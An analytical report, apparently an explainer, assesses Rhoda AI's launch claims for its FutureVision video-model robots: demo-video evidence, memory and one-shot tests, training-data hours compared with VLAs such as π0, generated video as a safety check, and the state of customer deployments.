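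In the launch release, Sandesh Patnam of the investor Premji Invest said he expected the first company to deploy capable robots at scale to gain an advantage by collecting "the long tail of real world edge cases", the very large number of unusual situations that are each rare. That is a good argument for deploying robots, but it also implies that a developer has not yet encountered many of these cases when it films its first long video.

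### How far to trust an uncut video

An uncut video is much better evidence than a highlight reel because Rhoda could not have removed a failed box from the middle or combined the best moments from several days. It also shows any missed grasps or flaps that will not open, and viewers can count the boxes, time them and note every drop. If nobody enters the frame for 90 minutes, the robot received no visible hands-on help during that time.

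The company still chose which run to publish. A robot that fails on 5% of boxes has only a 10% chance of getting through 45 boxes without a failure, but if its developer films ten 45-box runs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is perfect. If a perfect video were the best of ten attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 6.4% to about 11%. There is no sign that Rhoda picked its video this way, but it did not report the number of attempts. Without that number, the 6.4% limit applies only if the run was not selected for its success.

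Viewers cannot tell from a video whether someone removed badly damaged boxes beforehand, or whether the robot got stuck a minute after the recording ended. Remote control can also be hard to distinguish from autonomous operation, since the arms move either way. Rhoda describes its robots as autonomous, and nothing in the public record contradicts this, but an outside observer with access to the controls would have to confirm it.

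Assuming two minutes per box, the station handles 45 boxes, containing 450 kilograms of bearings, in an hour and a half. Either a conveyor or a person has to bring the boxes and take away the full totes. A plant would not normally call that an intervention, but if a person does it, it is still labor and affects how many people the station replaces.

### No intervention does not mean no errors

The release says the component-processing robot worked "without human intervention". The robot could still have made errors without anyone stepping in, such as missing a flap and trying again, putting plastic in with the cardboard, or sending a bag to recycling with a bearing still inside.

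Missed grasps may not matter much. If a normal cycle takes 100 seconds, the robot can lose 15 seconds to a second attempt and still finish in under two minutes. A successful retry is even encouraging, because closed-loop control is meant to recover from small mistakes. A lost bearing is more serious, because the robot carries on and the shortage is discovered later, perhaps on the assembly line. Dropping a bearing on a hard floor can also damage it without leaving a visible mark. A robot that stopped and called for help after losing or dropping a bearing would score worse on interventions but could be more useful to the factory.

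To find such errors, someone would have to check the totes and the waste after the run and report what share of boxes the robot had finished correctly. Jens Wiese, the investor whose praise appears in the launch release, set roughly this standard when he said that the real challenge "isn't solving it once" but delivering consistent output in production. Rhoda's long runs go well beyond solving a task once, but the release does not include a measure of consistency. Without the customer's targets, readers can't tell whether the robot beat a demanding standard or an easy one.

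Another robot maker has published figures closer to what a buyer would need, including a target and a success rate. In January 2026, Humanoid (2026), a British robotics company, reported on a six-week trial at Ford's innovation center in Cologne, where its wheeled robot carried totes and handled large metal car-body parts. According to Metrology News' *Humanoid Robot Proves Industrial Capability at Ford Cologne*, the robot moved totes with 8-kilogram loads for an hour without interruption, twice the target, and achieved 97% reliability. These figures deserve the same caution as Rhoda's, because the company has a product to sell and the trial took place at an innovation center.

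If 97% reliability means that three attempts in 100 fail, a robot like Humanoid's would have about a one-in-four chance of completing 45 cycles in a row without a failure. A flawless 90-minute decanting video would therefore be weak evidence that Rhoda's robot was more reliable than Humanoid's.

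## What did the laboratory demonstrations show about memory and unfamiliar objects?

Rhoda's laboratory demonstrations are fairly good evidence that a long visual memory helps its robots. The evidence that the robots can handle unfamiliar objects is much weaker, because only one demonstration, a sorting test, clearly included any. Rhoda gave no trial counts or success rates, so the demonstrations show what the robots could do on camera, but not how often they succeed.

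### Returns processing and the eight-frame comparison

In the returns demonstration, a robot unpacks, inspects, folds and repackages returned clothes, then puts them in a bin. Suppose the camera shows a folded shirt beside an open bag. If the shirt has just come out of the bag, the robot should inspect it. If the robot has already inspected and refolded it, the shirt should go back into a bag. The two images can look the same, so a model that has only the current image cannot reliably choose the next step.

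Rhoda AI compared its usual model, which has hundreds of frames of history, with one limited to the last eight frames. The usual model completed the job, while the eight-frame model repeated steps it had already finished. Eight frames cover a third of a second at 24 frames per second, or two seconds at four frames per second. The comparison shows that a couple of seconds of history is too little for this job, but not how much would be enough.

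The long-memory model's success was not guaranteed. *VPWEM* (2026), a paper on robot memory, warns that giving a model more history often makes it perform worse. One known cause is that a robot's next movement in recorded demonstrations usually resembles its last one, so a model that can see its own past may learn to continue the same movement regardless of the scene.

*Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a video-predicting model on six simulated tasks that require memory. Out of 300 attempts under each condition, the model succeeded in 23 with no history, 55 with a window of recent frames, 50 with the full history and 64 with a compressed summary of the past. Any memory was much better than none, but the full history was no better than the window, and even the best version failed in almost four out of five attempts. Rhoda trains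 its model on long histories, which may be why its model benefits from them.

The eight-frame model was also a weak competitor, since a robot can keep track of finished steps without a long video memory. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, compared three versions of a VLA on a real robot. One had only the current image, one also had written subgoals from a language model, and one had a selection of past images. Each version made ten attempts at each task:

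| Task | Current image only | Written subgoals | Past images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put out a set number of fruits | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Track a hidden cube | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pick up the same block again | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Copy a drawn pattern | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Written subgoals worked best for counting fruits, which is probably the task most like tracking steps in a returns job. A warehouse could also make the steps visible by giving inspected clothes their own tray, so that a single image shows what comes next. Long video memory is more valuable when nobody can arrange the station this way, or when the important information is hard to put into words, as with the drawn pattern. The table also shows that VLAs can have visual memory, so this advantage is not unique to video models.

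### The shell game

Rhoda showed its model playing a shell game as an example of long visual memory. In this game, someone hides an object under one of several identical cups and moves the cups around, and the player has to follow the right cup through every swap.

Returns processing requires the model to remember past steps, while the shell game requires it to track the cups continuously. A model with a fixed number of frames in its history can cover a longer job by spacing them further apart, but it is then more likely to miss two cups trading places between frames. One model that did both tasks with the same spacing would be more impressive than two models with settings chosen for each task.

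A single correct pick is weak evidence, because a guess among three cups is right a third of the time. Five correct picks in a row would be much stronger evidence, since guessing would produce them only once in 243 tries. They would also be an achievement by current standards, as the best version in Dai and colleagues' cube-tracking test on a real robot found the cube in only half its attempts. In a simulated test where containers swapped places, the VLA with past images succeeded 24% of the time. People chose correctly 92% of the time, although they only had to select the next action and a planner carried it out.

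This kind of memory could help a factory robot remember which of several identical closed boxes held a damaged part. But the game tests how the robot handles unfamiliar objects only if the cups or the hidden object are missing from its training recordings.

### Copying a single human demonstration

A long memory also lets Rhoda give its model a new task without retraining. A person performs the task once, and a recording of this goes into the model's history. The model then generates a video of the robot doing the same task, and the robot follows that video. Rhoda calls this one-shot learning.

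For item sorting, Rhoda trained the model on about a dozen objects on one table, then tried it in an office with objects that the task training had not covered. The robot had to work out from one example where things belonged, and also pick up the new objects. This demonstration comes closest to the launch claim about unseen objects because it changed both the objects and the surroundings.

The internet videos used in pre-training very likely include ordinary office items such as mugs and staplers. The test is still fair, since Rhoda intends the model to draw on those videos, but a factory's own parts could be harder. A custom metal bracket may rarely appear on the internet and may have only one place where a gripper can hold it securely.

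The most important missing detail is the success rate, but the cause of any failures would also be useful. If the robot put an object in the wrong place, that suggests the model did not identify the task from the demonstration. A dropped object suggests that it identified the task but could not handle the object's shape.

*GreenWAM* (2026), a paper on another video-predicting model, describes a small test in which a humanoid robot packed a bottle and a cap into a bag. The robot completed 43 of 45 instructions with familiar objects and scenes, and 21 of 25 when the objects or scenes were new. A VLA trained on the same demonstrations completed 38 of the familiar instructions and 19 of the new ones. The video model did better in both conditions, but its success rate fell by 12 percentage points in the new one, compared with 8 for the VLA. With only 25 attempts in the new condition, that difference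 could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that predicting video made the robot less sensitive to change.

In the drawing test, Rhoda's robot had to copy a person's drawing in both shape and stroke order. The finished picture doesn't reveal the order, so a model that used only the final image could reproduce the shape but would have to guess the order. Three separate strokes can be drawn in six orders, or 48 combinations if the direction of each stroke also counts, so one exact match is stronger evidence of memory than one correct pick in the shell game. This doesn't hold if the person drew in the usual order, from top to bottom and left to right, because a model could match the drawing by defaulting to that order. Using a deliberately odd order would rule out that explanation.

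The drawing test mostly tests whether the robot can follow a new movement. It adds little support to the claim about unseen objects, since the robot can hold the same pen every time. This skill could be useful for jobs such as applying glue along a new path, if the robot can copy the path accurately enough.

Rhoda is still researching this way of instructing robots. In his interview with Koetsier, Wooten guessed that robots were one to two years away from doing a task from text or visual instructions without being trained for it. The sorting and drawing tests are best read as early research results, not as features a factory could buy at launch.

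### Checking a robot through generated video

Rhoda claims that engineers can use generated video of predicted runs to inspect a robot's behavior and verify its safety. To generate a run, engineers start the video model from real frames and feed its predictions back in until the video covers the whole task. To compare two versions of the model, they can start both from the same frames, generate many runs with each, and count how often the robot completes the task or its arm enters a forbidden area. This takes few resources and doesn't require moving a robot.

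During a predicted run, the model receives no new camera images to correct it, so it generates both the robot's decisions and their consequences. If it wrongly predicts that a torn bag will hold, the video shows the robot lifting the bag intact. The video also leaves out the conversion into arm movements, so it would not show mistakes in that step.

Predicted video can still reveal bad decisions, especially under familiar conditions. *GreenWAM* compares the frames its model predicted with what happened next in simulation. In 19 of 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes, the model had correctly predicted the outcome, such as an object falling beside its target. An engineer watching the predictions could have spotted those failures. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) shows two cases in which the generated video was wrong. In one, the robot was told to draw a line on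 a whiteboard, but the video did not show it drawing, and the robot followed the video.

The predictions became much less trustworthy when the GreenWAM researchers changed the background, clutter, lighting and table height. This makes them weakest as a safety check in unfamiliar scenes, where a factory would most want one. In 13 of 20 failures, the model had misread the scene. Sometimes its prediction didn't match what happened, and sometimes it predicted that the robot would grasp the wrong object, which it then did. The robot succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27% of those with the least accurate, which made up a third of all episodes.

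A generated run works as a test only if it succeeds or fails as the real run would. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot models, calls this outcome preservation. Errors often make the robot look more successful than it would be. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its comparison models tended to show completed tasks after failed grasps. In *RoboWorld* (2026), generated scenes usually stayed stable until the robot touched an object, which might then fall apart or change shape. Industrial handling mostly involves touching things, so this weakness would affect most of the jobs Rhoda has in mind.

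*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on pairs of similar scenes in which a small change sharply reduced a robot's success. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the generated runs understated the difference. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut success from 100% to 0% in the reference simulator. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. The researchers deliberately chose pairs with large drops, which a safety check has to catch, and the models may do better on smaller drops.

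*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports much better agreement. Its video model estimated the success rates of six robot controllers over 540 evaluations, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. This supports Rhoda's claim that generated video can help compare configurations. It is weaker support for the safety claim, because an average over 90 sessions per controller can be accurate even if the model misses the one session in which a robot acts dangerously. The study's video model also took its action sequences from separate controllers, whereas FutureVision's would be checking its own decisions, so a single mistake could corrupt both the plan and the predicted result.

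A bad predicted run is therefore a good reason to keep a robot off the factory floor, but a good one is only weak evidence that the robot is safe. Comparing predictions with real footage while the robot works would probably be more useful. In the changed GreenWAM scenes, episodes with accurate predictions over the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. FutureVision already generates the predicted frames and receives the real ones moments later, so it could stop and call for help when they no longer match. That could prevent a long series of bad picks, but would be too late to stop a fast collision.

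## How much robot data does a new task need?

Rhoda says FutureVision can learn a new industrial task from 10 to 20 hours of robot recordings, and its founders contrast this with 10,000 hours or more for VLAs. The low figure is believable, but the contrast is misleading because VLA developers report needing similar hours to teach one task to a model that has already been broadly trained.

The amount of data matters most to a plant that changes its products often, since each change can make a robot's training out of date. Wooten's estimate of $200,000 to $300,000 a year for a workstation with three shifts equals about $33 to $50 an hour if the plant runs 250 days a year. At that rate, ten hours of a person's time to record demonstrations costs $500 at most, which a plant could afford every month. Ten thousand hours would cost at least $330,000 and take one robot more than a year and a half,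 even running 24 hours every working day, and the plant might have stopped making the product by then.

### What the company's figures count

In its technical post, Rhoda AI reports 11 hours of robot data for decanting and 17 for container breakdown, and gives 10 to 20 hours as the general range. The launch release also gives ten hours as the low end, but the notes to a RoboPapers podcast episode with three Rhoda AI researchers give "as little as 20 hours of in-domain data", meaning recordings of the task itself. Wooten later gave a figure of eight to ten hours for unpacking goods and recycling the materials, slightly less than the 11 hours reported for decanting, which sounds like much the same job. He may have been rounding, or Rhoda may have improved its method. The 10 to 20 hour range is safer for planning.

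The inverse dynamics model, which converts predicted video into movement, needs about ten hours of data for each type of robot. If those recordings are separate from the task recordings, the first task on a new arm would require 20 to 30 hours of data, and later tasks on the same arm 10 to 20. The extra ten hours is a small requirement, which helps Rhoda's plan to license the system for other companies' robots.

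These figures cover recording time only. Someone also has to set up the station, train the model, test it and record more examples of whatever went wrong. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same process for customers who adapt the company's VLAs to their own robots. One of them, the robot maker Almond, needed four days to get a model that deburrs spacers (removes the rough edges left by machining). Physical Intelligence doesn't say how many hours of data this took. Rhoda reports hours of data but not the total number of days, which would probably matter more to a plant manager planning a product change.

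Hours are also a crude measure of what a model can learn from the recordings. At two minutes per box, 11 hours of decanting would show about 330 boxes, or fewer if the person steering the arms is slower than the finished robot. A packaging defect that affects one box in 200 would appear once or twice. An operator who deliberately included torn and crushed boxes could teach the model more in the same time. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a recent VLA. Removing the most varied fifth of its robot data made the model much worse at short tasks it had never seen, while removing a random fifth did far less harm.

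### Where the 10,000 hours come from

Wooten told Koetsier that some VLAs had needed roughly 10,000 hours of recordings for a job he considered fairly simple. In TBPN Digest, Singh put the figure at tens of thousands of hours. Neither account names a model.

Wooten's number matches the total for π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, but those hours covered 68 tasks. Black, Brown and colleagues report in *π0* (2024) that they pre-trained the model on more than 10,000 hours of data from seven robot configurations, an average of roughly 150 hours per task. They defined a task broadly. Clearing a table, for example, included many kinds of dishes, cutlery and trash. They then post-trained the model for particular jobs, using five hours of data for the simplest and 100 or more for the most complex.

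Physical Intelligence (2025) gave a lower range when it released π0 for anyone to use, 13 months before Rhoda's launch. In its own experiments, one to 20 hours of data was enough to fine-tune the model for a variety of tasks. The company warned that results would vary and said it did not expect every attempt on other people's robots to succeed.

| Stage of training | FutureVision | π0 |
|---|---|---|
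| Broad pre-training | Hundreds of years of video | Internet images and text, then over 10,000 hours of robot data |
| Fitting a new type of arm | About 10 hours | No separate figure |
| Learning one task | 10 to 20 hours | 1 to 20 hours for a variety of tasks, 100 or more for the hardest |

Rhoda's founders are therefore comparing the last stage of their own training with an earlier stage of their rivals'. For a single task, the two ranges overlap almost completely. In pre-training, Rhoda uses far more data than π0 did, since even 200 years of video is about 1.75 million hours. Rhoda can use this much because the video already exists.

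Rhoda may still have an advantage on difficult jobs. Decanting has many steps and involves soft, unpredictable packaging, so it is arguably closer to laundry folding, at the hard end of π0's range. If a VLA needed 100 hours of data to learn decanting, Rhoda's 11 hours would be about a ninth as much. But pulling a crumpled shirt from a pile and folding it neatly could easily be harder than opening a box, in which case the advantage might disappear. The reliability each model reached also matters, because the last few percentage points of reliability can take more data than everything before them. A fair test would train both models on the same 11 hours of recordings, run them on the same boxes and count how many each finished correctly.

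It would help to include a third model with no pre-training. Black and colleagues did this when they taught π0 to put a plastic container in a microwave, an appliance that was not in its pre-training data. With one hour of recordings, π0 did much better than the other methods. With five hours, the other methods did about as well as π0, and the best of them had learned only from recordings of the task. The researchers ran just ten trials per task, so small differences mean little. Still, a robot can sometimes learn a job from a few hours of data without any broad training, so a low number of hours does not show that internet video made the difference. The launch release has no comparison with a model without pre-training.

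### Does a VLA's pre-training teach it to move?

Rhoda replies by repeating its objection that a VLA's internet pre-training teaches language and recognition but not movement. Wooten called this the "fundamental flaw" of VLAs in his interview with Koetsier. He said developers had responded by collecting more and more robot data, including one announced collection of 700,000 hours.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "post-training". Wooten uses it for everything after training on internet data, including huge collections of robot data. Black and colleagues call their 10,000 hours pre-training, because the data covers many tasks and a narrower stage follows. The same hours can therefore look like data required for a new task in Wooten's account and like a shared foundation in theirs. Black and colleagues' description is more useful for a factory, because a customer that adapts a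 finished VLA does not have to record the 10,000 hours again.

The rest of Wooten's argument is stronger, because people did have to record all that robot data by hand. *mimic-video* argues that a video model can take over the planning, so that only a small second model has to learn from scarce robot actions. This saves the developer a lot of work. It could also help a customer whose task is unusual, because pre-training helped π0 most on tasks that resembled those it already knew, and hundreds of years of video should contain movements that 68 robot tasks do not.

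Results from real workplaces suggest that robot pre-training teaches movement. Physical Intelligence (2026) published figures from two customers about two weeks before Rhoda's launch. Weave, whose robots fold laundry, found that including its own recordings in the model's pre-training cut missed grasps by 42% and halved how often a person had to step in. This result is evidence against the idea that VLAs learn movement only from training on a specific task. It also partly supports Wooten, since the improvement came from more robot data.

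The other customer, Ultra, packs online orders in working warehouses. One of its robots ran for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, Ultra's remote staff would have helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Wooten's remark that virtually no data-trained robots had made it out of the lab was therefore too sweeping.

### Correcting, generalizing and retraining

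Within a few paragraphs, Rhoda AI's launch release discusses correcting movements in real time, learning new tasks, and adapting to changing materials, layouts and workflows. A reader could mistake these for a single ability, but they are easier to tell apart at a kitting station.

Suppose the robot has learned to pack a bottle of cleaning fluid, and the bottle rolls as the gripper approaches. The robot changes course. This correction within a task depends on the speed of the control loop and needs no new data.

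Next, the supplier switches to a taller bottle with a handle. The job is the same, but nothing in the recordings looks quite like this bottle, and the old grip may not hold it. Broad pre-training should help most here. The launch claim about unseen objects depends on this ability to handle a new variant without retraining. Rhoda's best evidence for it is the laboratory sorting test, for which the company reported no success rate.

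Then a customer asks for a tied coil of cable in the same package. Tying is a new task, so someone has to record demonstrations and train the model again.

The figure of 10 to 20 hours applies only to the cable task. A robot could learn to tie cables in ten hours and still drop every tall bottle. Fast learning is at most an indirect sign that a model generalizes well, because a model with a good general sense of how things move should need less help both to learn new tasks and to handle unfamiliar objects. In practice, if the tall bottle keeps slipping, the plant has to record new data and retrain the model, so a change that should have required no extra work takes a day or more.

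Ai and colleagues found that a changed workflow can be just as difficult for a trained robot. In their recordings, robots cleared a table by putting trash in a trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. The researchers then told the robot to do the opposite. Earlier VLAs struggled to follow the new instruction, while π0.7 followed it much more often. A factory could run a similar test, for example by telling a decanting robot to put the bearings in a different tote, but the launch release doesn't include one.

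### When the items change every few hours

Wooten described a kitting station where a new type of item might arrive every two hours. A ten-hour recording session for each type would end eight hours after the plant had finished with it. For a task that stays the same for years, he said, eight to ten hours of training is very little.

Many real stations fall between these cases. If the same 50 items keep returning, a plant could record ten hours of data for each, or 500 hours in total. That is a large project, but the plant would do it only once. The method doesn't work when the items are always new, as they might be in a warehouse that packs goods for many sellers.

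Wooten's concern about training time makes sense only if he expects a fair number of new items to need their own recordings. Picking up an item and putting it in a package is largely the same job whatever the item is, so if FutureVision could reliably handle objects it had never seen, most new items would be variants and need no training. His expectation is realistic for current robots but more modest than the launch publicity.

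Rhoda intends to teach robots new tasks with words or a single demonstration, which Wooten put one to two years away. A job advertisement posted two months after the launch, Rhoda AI's *Research Member of Technical Staff* (2026), fits that timetable. The role involves researching ways to adapt the model to new tasks from very few demonstrations, and using reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through trial and error, to surpass what copying human demonstrations can achieve. Companies also advertise for work that is already well advanced, so this is only a hint about how much remains to be done.

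By April 2026, one VLA, π0.7, could already do some short tasks with no robot data for them, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues, who built it, acknowledge that earlier VLAs could not solve new tasks and often needed task-specific fine-tuning even for instructions in their training data, which is close to Rhoda's own criticism. Longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex for a single command, so a person coached the robot with spoken-style instructions for each step, such as opening the air fryer. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. With that model, the robot could do the whole job alone about as well as it had with a coach, and nobody had to steer it by hand at any point.

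Coaching would suit a kitting station well, because a supervisor could talk the robot through a new item in minutes. But the model's other training data included appliances similar to the air fryer, an advantage that an odd-shaped machine part might not have.

The same model also folded shirts on a pair of industrial arms for which it had no laundry data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators steering those arms through the task for the first time succeeded 80.6% of the time. That is impressive for a robot with no practice, and it makes Wooten's estimate of one to two years look reasonable for a demonstration. Regular use is a harder standard, because a station that packed 30 kits an hour and failed on one in five would need help every ten minutes.

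## Who were the customers, and were the robots in production?

Rhoda has not publicly named a customer for FutureVision. Its statements suggest the robots were still in trials in mid-2026, with a first production deployment planned in Wolfsburg, Germany, for the last quarter of the year. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that the deployment has begun.

### Customers without names

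In the launch release, Rhoda AI described its customers only as "leading industrial partners across manufacturing and logistics". A partner could be a paying customer or a plant that lent floor space for a test. Singh named no customers in his launch-day interview, according to TBPN Digest. SiliconANGLE came closest to identifying a partner, reporting Rhoda's statement that it had run successful tests with an automotive firm using off-the-shelf parts. That firm may be the high-volume manufacturer mentioned in the release, but Rhoda has not confirmed this.

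The closest thing to a customer's opinion in the release is praise from Jens Wiese, a former Volkswagen executive who was speaking for the investor Leitmotif, not Volkswagen. His opinion carries some weight because he knows the car industry and investors often see test data that the public does not. But he described no particular test, whereas a plant manager could have reported how often staff had to help the robot.

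Rhoda's job advertisements offer a better clue. In June 2026, the company was hiring someone to run its installations in Europe, and Rhoda AI's *Field Deployment Lead* describes a first production phase in Wolfsburg. Volkswagen's headquarters factory is in that city, according to CompleteCar.ie's *Volkswagen unleashes Gen.Urban robot car*. Together with the automotive test and Wiese's career, this makes Volkswagen the obvious guess.

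This is still only a guess. The ad also refers to "Tier-1 industrial production environments", and in the car industry a tier-one company sells parts directly to carmakers. These suppliers often build plants near their biggest customers, so the Wolfsburg site could belong to one of them. Emptying boxes of bearings would be useful in either a carmaker's plant or a supplier's.

### Where a trial ends and production begins

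A robot can work in a production environment long before anyone depends on it. The carmaker BMW Group has published the steps it follows with new robots. It starts with a theoretical assessment, then tests the robot in the manufacturer's laboratory on real jobs from BMW plants. If that goes well, BMW tries the robot under real production conditions in one of its own plants, and only then starts the pilot phase. A robot in that plant trial would already fit Rhoda's statement about "autonomous operation in production environments", even before the pilot began. BMW is no more precise in its own headline, where it announces humanoid robots "in production" in Germany for what the text calls a pilot project.

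Rhoda's ads describe a similar sequence. The *Senior Applications Engineer* ad, also from June, lists customer projects that include a proof of principle, a proof of concept and then "robotics as a service", in which the customer pays to use a robot instead of buying it. The ad for the deployment lead adds the steps between a successful trial and routine work, including a site acceptance test, in which the customer's technical team checks the installed system before putting it into use.

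| Stage | What usually happens | Public evidence for Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of principle | The robot shows that it can do the hardest steps | No separate results |
| Proof of concept | The robot does the customer's job in a limited trial | Bearing boxes and containers |
| Site acceptance test | The customer checks the installed system | None |
| Production ramp | The robot does real work with extra staff nearby | Planned for Wolfsburg |
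| Steady operation | The customer relies on the robot's output | None |

The March technical post called both of its industrial tasks customer proofs of concept. In his interview with Koetsier, online by mid-July, Wooten used the same term for all of Rhoda's customer work and said production shipments would come later in the year. The ad for the deployment lead gives a more specific date: "We will have the first industrial deployments in the field by Q4-2026." A version of the ad dated 24 July, Rhoda AI's *Field Deployment Lead* (2026), gives the same target.

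That sentence seems to conflict with the March release, in which Rhoda said the new funding would support the "expansion of industrial deployments", implying that some already existed. Both could be true if the ad refers only to the first deployments in Europe, since the job is based in Munich. But Wooten was talking about the whole company, so his account suggests that the ad refers to Rhoda's first deployments anywhere. In that case, the "deployments" in the March release were probably trials.

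Two job ads from August seem to describe a company further along. Rhoda AI's *Fleet Response Engineer* (2026) describes a job handling faults from robots "deployed at customer sites and in internal testing", and Rhoda AI's *Senior Fleet Software Engineer* (2026) mentions a "growing fleet of deployed robots". Rhoda may have begun regular operations in the United States by then. Or it may count trial robots as deployed, or have written the ads for work it expected the new engineers to do a few months later. Neither ad gives a number of robots or names a customer, so they are weak evidence of production, but they do show that Rhoda was preparing to support robots around the clock.

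In early September, Singh told A3 (2026), a North American automation trade association, that Rhoda's robot could be "the first autonomous manipulation-capable robot that's deployed at scale". The writer of A3's newsletter was openly surprised, since Rhoda had not yet announced the robot. Singh's prediction implies that Rhoda had not reached that scale by September. It also depends on what counts as a manipulation robot. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an assessment of what robots could do in 2026, found that companies already use robots commercially for simple handling tasks in controlled settings, while most other handling and assembly tasks remained largely in the lab. It would therefore be normal for Rhoda still to be running trials.

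### The people beside the robot

The plan for Wolfsburg shows what Rhoda expects early production to involve. For the first month or two, the deployment lead covers the day shift on site, alongside contract operators. Once the robot is running steadily, a third contract operator takes over that shift, which suggests one operator on each of three shifts. The operators' duties include responding to errors and handing over to the next shift. A local service company handles repairs they can't do.

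Extra staff make sense while a new machine settles in, but keeping them on would affect the economics. Three contract operators might cost about as much as the workers the robot replaces. On Mayfield's revenue projection, two or three robots would bring in only enough to pay the operators, leaving nothing for hardware, computing or repairs. Ten robots could cover their pay much more easily. The ad does not give the number of robots planned for Wolfsburg, so it is unclear which case applies.

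Some help could also come from headquarters. According to the ad, the deployment lead would have a direct line to a Remote Operations Center there, and the ad for the applications engineer lists experience with teleoperation or remote robot management as an advantage. Many robot companies monitor their machines remotely, and the ads do not show that Rhoda's staff steer robots during customers' work. Still, the possibility makes it important to define "without human intervention", and a useful production figure would count help from California as well as help from the person beside the arm.

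Rhoda told applicants for the applications job that its robots are "ready for field deployment directly after a successful POC" (proof of concept). After the trial, however, Rhoda's deployment lead still has to prepare the site, install the robot, connect it to the customer's equipment and get through the acceptance test before the month or two of close supervision begins. A trial that ended in March could therefore lead to production in the autumn even if nothing went wrong.

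### Certified arms now, a wheeled robot later

Rhoda began its search for hardware with humanoids, because they seemed to have all the joints it might need. Wooten told Koetsier that the company had looked at more than 120 machines before it settled on its present industrial arm, which it buys from a partner he did not name. He said Rhoda had used this setup for its proofs of concept and would ship it to production customers in 2026. The European job ads list experience with "Flexiv Rizon arms" as desirable, so Flexiv may be the supplier, but they also accept experience with comparable machines.

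Lifting capacity was a problem partly because of how manufacturers state it. Wooten complained that a robot described as lifting ten kilograms may manage this only briefly, as a peak load, when a factory needs to know the rated load that it can lift repeatedly. The difference matters in a job like decanting, which repeats the same lift many times. At two minutes per ten-kilogram box, a station running 24 hours a day would lift 7.2 tonnes of bearings daily. Over three years of 250 working days, it would handle 540,000 boxes. A motor that overheats slightly on each lift might survive a demonstration but fail within weeks.

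These conditions explain Singh's targets for Rhoda's own robot, which are to lift 25 kilograms all day and run reliably for three years. The containers in Rhoda's folding demonstration weigh about 23 kilograms, so a robot that met the target could lift a whole one with about 2 kilograms to spare. The margin would be smaller if the 25 kilograms has to include the gripper, as payload figures for industrial arms usually do. Singh told A3 that most humanoids are "toys" by comparison because they cannot lift even modest weights reliably day after day.

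Humanoid, the company from the Ford trial, already has a wheeled robot. Humanoid's *HMND 01 Alpha Wheeled* lists a payload of 15 kilograms and an average running time of four hours. Rhoda is aiming for two-thirds more weight and a full working day, although its robot could presumably recharge or have its battery changed during breaks. Both companies supplied their own numbers, but Rhoda's are still goals for a machine it had not announced by September, while Humanoid's are specifications for a product.

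Rhoda chose wheels partly because of the emergency stop, which any robot needs before it can be certified for a factory or warehouse floor. A wheeled robot can stand still when it loses power, but a tall one can still tip over if it brakes hard while holding a heavy box at arm's length. A heavy base makes tipping less likely, and Humanoid's robot weighs 300 kilograms and is 2.2 meters tall. But a heavier robot does more harm if it hits someone, so it has to detect people earlier or drive more slowly.

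The industrial arm's safety certificate is an advantage for Rhoda, but it does not show that a complete station is safe. The applications engineer in Munich has to make sure that every European deployment meets the safety standards and the rules for the required CE mark. Each installation needs this check because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a sharp one, and people may walk past it at some sites.

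The wheeled robot will have to be certified from scratch. Until then, it will have the same shortcoming Wooten criticized in other companies' humanoids. Good results with the fixed arms would make customers more confident in the model, but would help little in certifying a new machine that drives around among workers.

### A station built around the job

Wooten says an arm on a fixed platform lacks "reachability". Rhoda AI's *Application Engineer* (2026), a job ad from April, shows that the company deals with this by having an engineer design grippers, workstations and fixtures for customers' projects. A fixture holds an object in a known position, so the robot does not have to search for it or adjust to a new angle each time.

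Designing the station this way is good engineering because it removes much of the disorder before the model has to handle it. But it also makes the results harder to interpret. If a fixture holds the tote in the same place for every box, even a thousand successful boxes provide no evidence that the model could find a tote somewhere else.

Fixed stations also limit what Rhoda can show about changing layouts. The layout mostly changes when someone decides to change it, while the materials can change with every box. If the plant moves the tote to the other side of the aisle, the arm can't reach it, and someone has to move the platform regardless of how good the model is. Much larger boxes from a new supplier could also require a different gripper, even with a better model.

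Moving the whole station to another hall might be comparatively easy, because the arm, cameras and fixtures would keep the same positions relative to one another. Only the background and lighting would change. The move would be a fair test of Singh's argument that broad video training makes a robot less sensitive to its surroundings, and Rhoda could run it with its present hardware.

A wheeled robot could follow the tote across the aisle, which would bring Rhoda closer to what many readers probably imagined in March. But each time the robot parks, it may stop a few centimeters from its previous position or at a slightly different angle, so an unchanged shelf will look different to its cameras. The proofs of concept used fixed arms, so they offer little evidence of how well the model can handle this variation.

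### Licensing the model

Rhoda plans to license FutureVision for other companies' hardware. This is attractive because factories already own many robot arms, so customers could use the model without waiting for Rhoda's new robot or needing Rhoda to build one for each of them.

The customer would need more than access to the model. In the April ad, the application engineer also works with the people who steer the robots to collect training data, then fits the model to the customer's job. A licensee would have to do this work itself or pay someone else to do it. It might also need new recordings if it changed the cameras or the gripper.

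By the summer, Rhoda was hiring in Europe to provide complete robots as a service. It had not publicly named a licensee. A first license would test Rhoda's claim about different hardware, because outside engineers would have to make FutureVision work on an arm that Rhoda had not chosen. If several of them succeeded, that would support the claim much better than another Rhoda video.

### What other companies have disclosed

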